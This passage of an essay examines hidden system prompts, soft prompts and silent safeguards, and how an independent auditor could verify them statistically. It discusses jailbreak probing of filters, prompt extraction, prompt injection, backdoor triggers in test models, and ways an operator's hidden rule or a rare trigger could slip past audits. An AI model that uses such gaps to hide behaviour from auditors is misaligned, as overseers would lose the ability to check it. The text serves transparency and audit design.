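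*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* makes the best case for hiding a safeguard completely, although its author opposes Anthropic's policy. Many automated jailbreaks try thousands of variations on a prompt and keep those that get past the filter. If the service announces each time the filter acts, attackers learn which attempts failed. A model that quietly gives a slightly worse answer provides a much weaker signal. But the author wonders why, if silence works so well, Anthropic didn't use it against cyberattacks, where the danger seems greater. One reader commented that a well-funded state would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers, so only ordinary users would be fooled. Another doubted this, because an attacker who has never seen the model's best work has nothing to compare a weakened answer with.

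Companies can generally keep their text prompts private already, and many do, so an operator who moves a private prompt into a soft prompt takes away nothing that users had a right to see. Users do lose the chance to extract the prompt, which matters because leaks have taught the public a lot about how companies instruct their models. The change is bigger for staff and auditors, who could read the private text but can't read the vectors. The usual arguments for trade secrets don't justify hiding the instructions from them, since they can sign confidentiality agreements.

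### Writing prompts that can be published

An operator can avoid much of the conflict by writing a prompt that would do no harm if it leaked. In *Hidden Context Exposure*, Eric (2026) points out that keeping text off the user's screen doesn't make it confidential. Eric also discusses a change made by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. Its 2026 list of the main risks of language models replaces "System Prompt Leakage" with "Hidden Context Exposure", which also covers retrieved documents and tool descriptions.

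It therefore makes sense to keep real secrets out of the prompt. The application's code can hold passwords and access keys, and it can check whether a customer is entitled to a refund before issuing it. A user who reads the refund policy then gains nothing, because the code enforces it. What remains in the prompt is mostly tone, general guidance and rules that customers could reasonably know. Anthropic, a leading company, publishes an archive of its chat prompts and remains in business.

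Publishing the instructions also has commercial advantages. After Grok's troubles in July 2025, Willison told the Associated Press that anyone building software on a model needs transparency. A company that uses another firm's model is responsible for what the model does, so unexpected instructions can cost it money.

Publishing a carefully tuned set of examples lets competitors benefit from the work. It may also help attackers, since injected commands were more successful in the ExtraHerO tests when the attacker knew the prompt. An operator could instead publish the rules that affect users and keep the examples private. Zhuang and colleagues found that ordinary text works well after a soft prompt, so the private part could be vectors and the public part text. But users would have to trust that the private part contained only examples.

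### Depositing the source prompt with an auditor

An operator that insists on vectors or trained weights could compromise by giving the source prompt to an independent auditor in confidence. The auditor reads the prompt, runs the model once with it and once with its replacement, and checks that the model behaves similarly both times. Users still can't see the instructions.

The auditor first has to decide what counts as a difference. Wording varies between runs of the same prompt, so it makes more sense to compare decisions, such as whether the assistant granted a refund or mentioned a competitor.

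Suppose the auditor draws 300 random queries from the service's normal traffic and finds no differences. Let p be the true share of queries on which the two versions would differ. If the queries are independent, the chance of seeing no differences in n queries is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, this gives p = 0.0099, or about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of finding nothing. The bound is approximately 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 queries.

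Even with a bound of 1%, a service that answers a million queries a day could still give 10,000 replies a day that the source prompt wouldn't have produced. The bound also holds only if the auditor notices every difference. If the auditor's method catches only 80% of them, the bound rises to 0.0099/0.8, or about 1.2%.

The bound applies only to the kind of queries the auditor sampled, and a rare trigger is easy to miss. Anthropic expected its silent safeguards to affect 0.03% of traffic. If all of those queries had produced a visible difference, 300 random queries would still have missed them with a probability of

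(1 − 0.0003)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91

It would take about 10,000 queries to bring that down to 5%. Even 10,000 may not help if the trigger is deliberate, like the secret codes in Goel and colleagues' test models. The code might never appear in normal traffic until somebody who knows it types it in, so the test might show nothing about how the model responds to it.

The deposited prompt lets the auditor choose better test questions than random sampling would. If the prompt allows refunds within 30 days, the auditor can ask about faulty and working products bought 29, 30 and 31 days ago. Testing each rule at its limits would catch many of the mistakes that a soft prompt is likely to cause. The auditor should also include harmful requests and jailbreaks, since steering can weaken refusals without affecting ordinary replies. These tests still won't find an extra rule that the operator has trained in and left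 out of the deposited prompt.

Honest operators may also fail the test. When researchers replaced real system prompts with vectors, the vectors lost much of the prompts' function, so an auditor should expect differences. With three differences in 300 queries, for example, the upper bound on the rate of differences rises to about 2.6%. The auditor then has to decide which differences matter, and an operator who planted one on purpose could call it a training error.

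It would be safer for the operator to hand over the text and for the auditor to train the soft prompt or adapter from it, using questions the operator hadn't seen. The operator could then add a hidden rule only by writing it in the text, where the auditor would read it, or by building it into the underlying model beforehand. The auditor has to choose the questions independently, because Aidakhmetov and colleagues' attack passes a check that recalculates the vector from texts the supplier chose.

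In either case, the auditor has to confirm that the operator deploys the version that passed. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, can show that two files are identical, but the auditor needs access to the running service to know which file it loads. xAI's published prompts were readable and still didn't match what Grok was using. The operator would also need a new test after every change to the prompt or the model, which could be a heavy burden if the instructions change every week.
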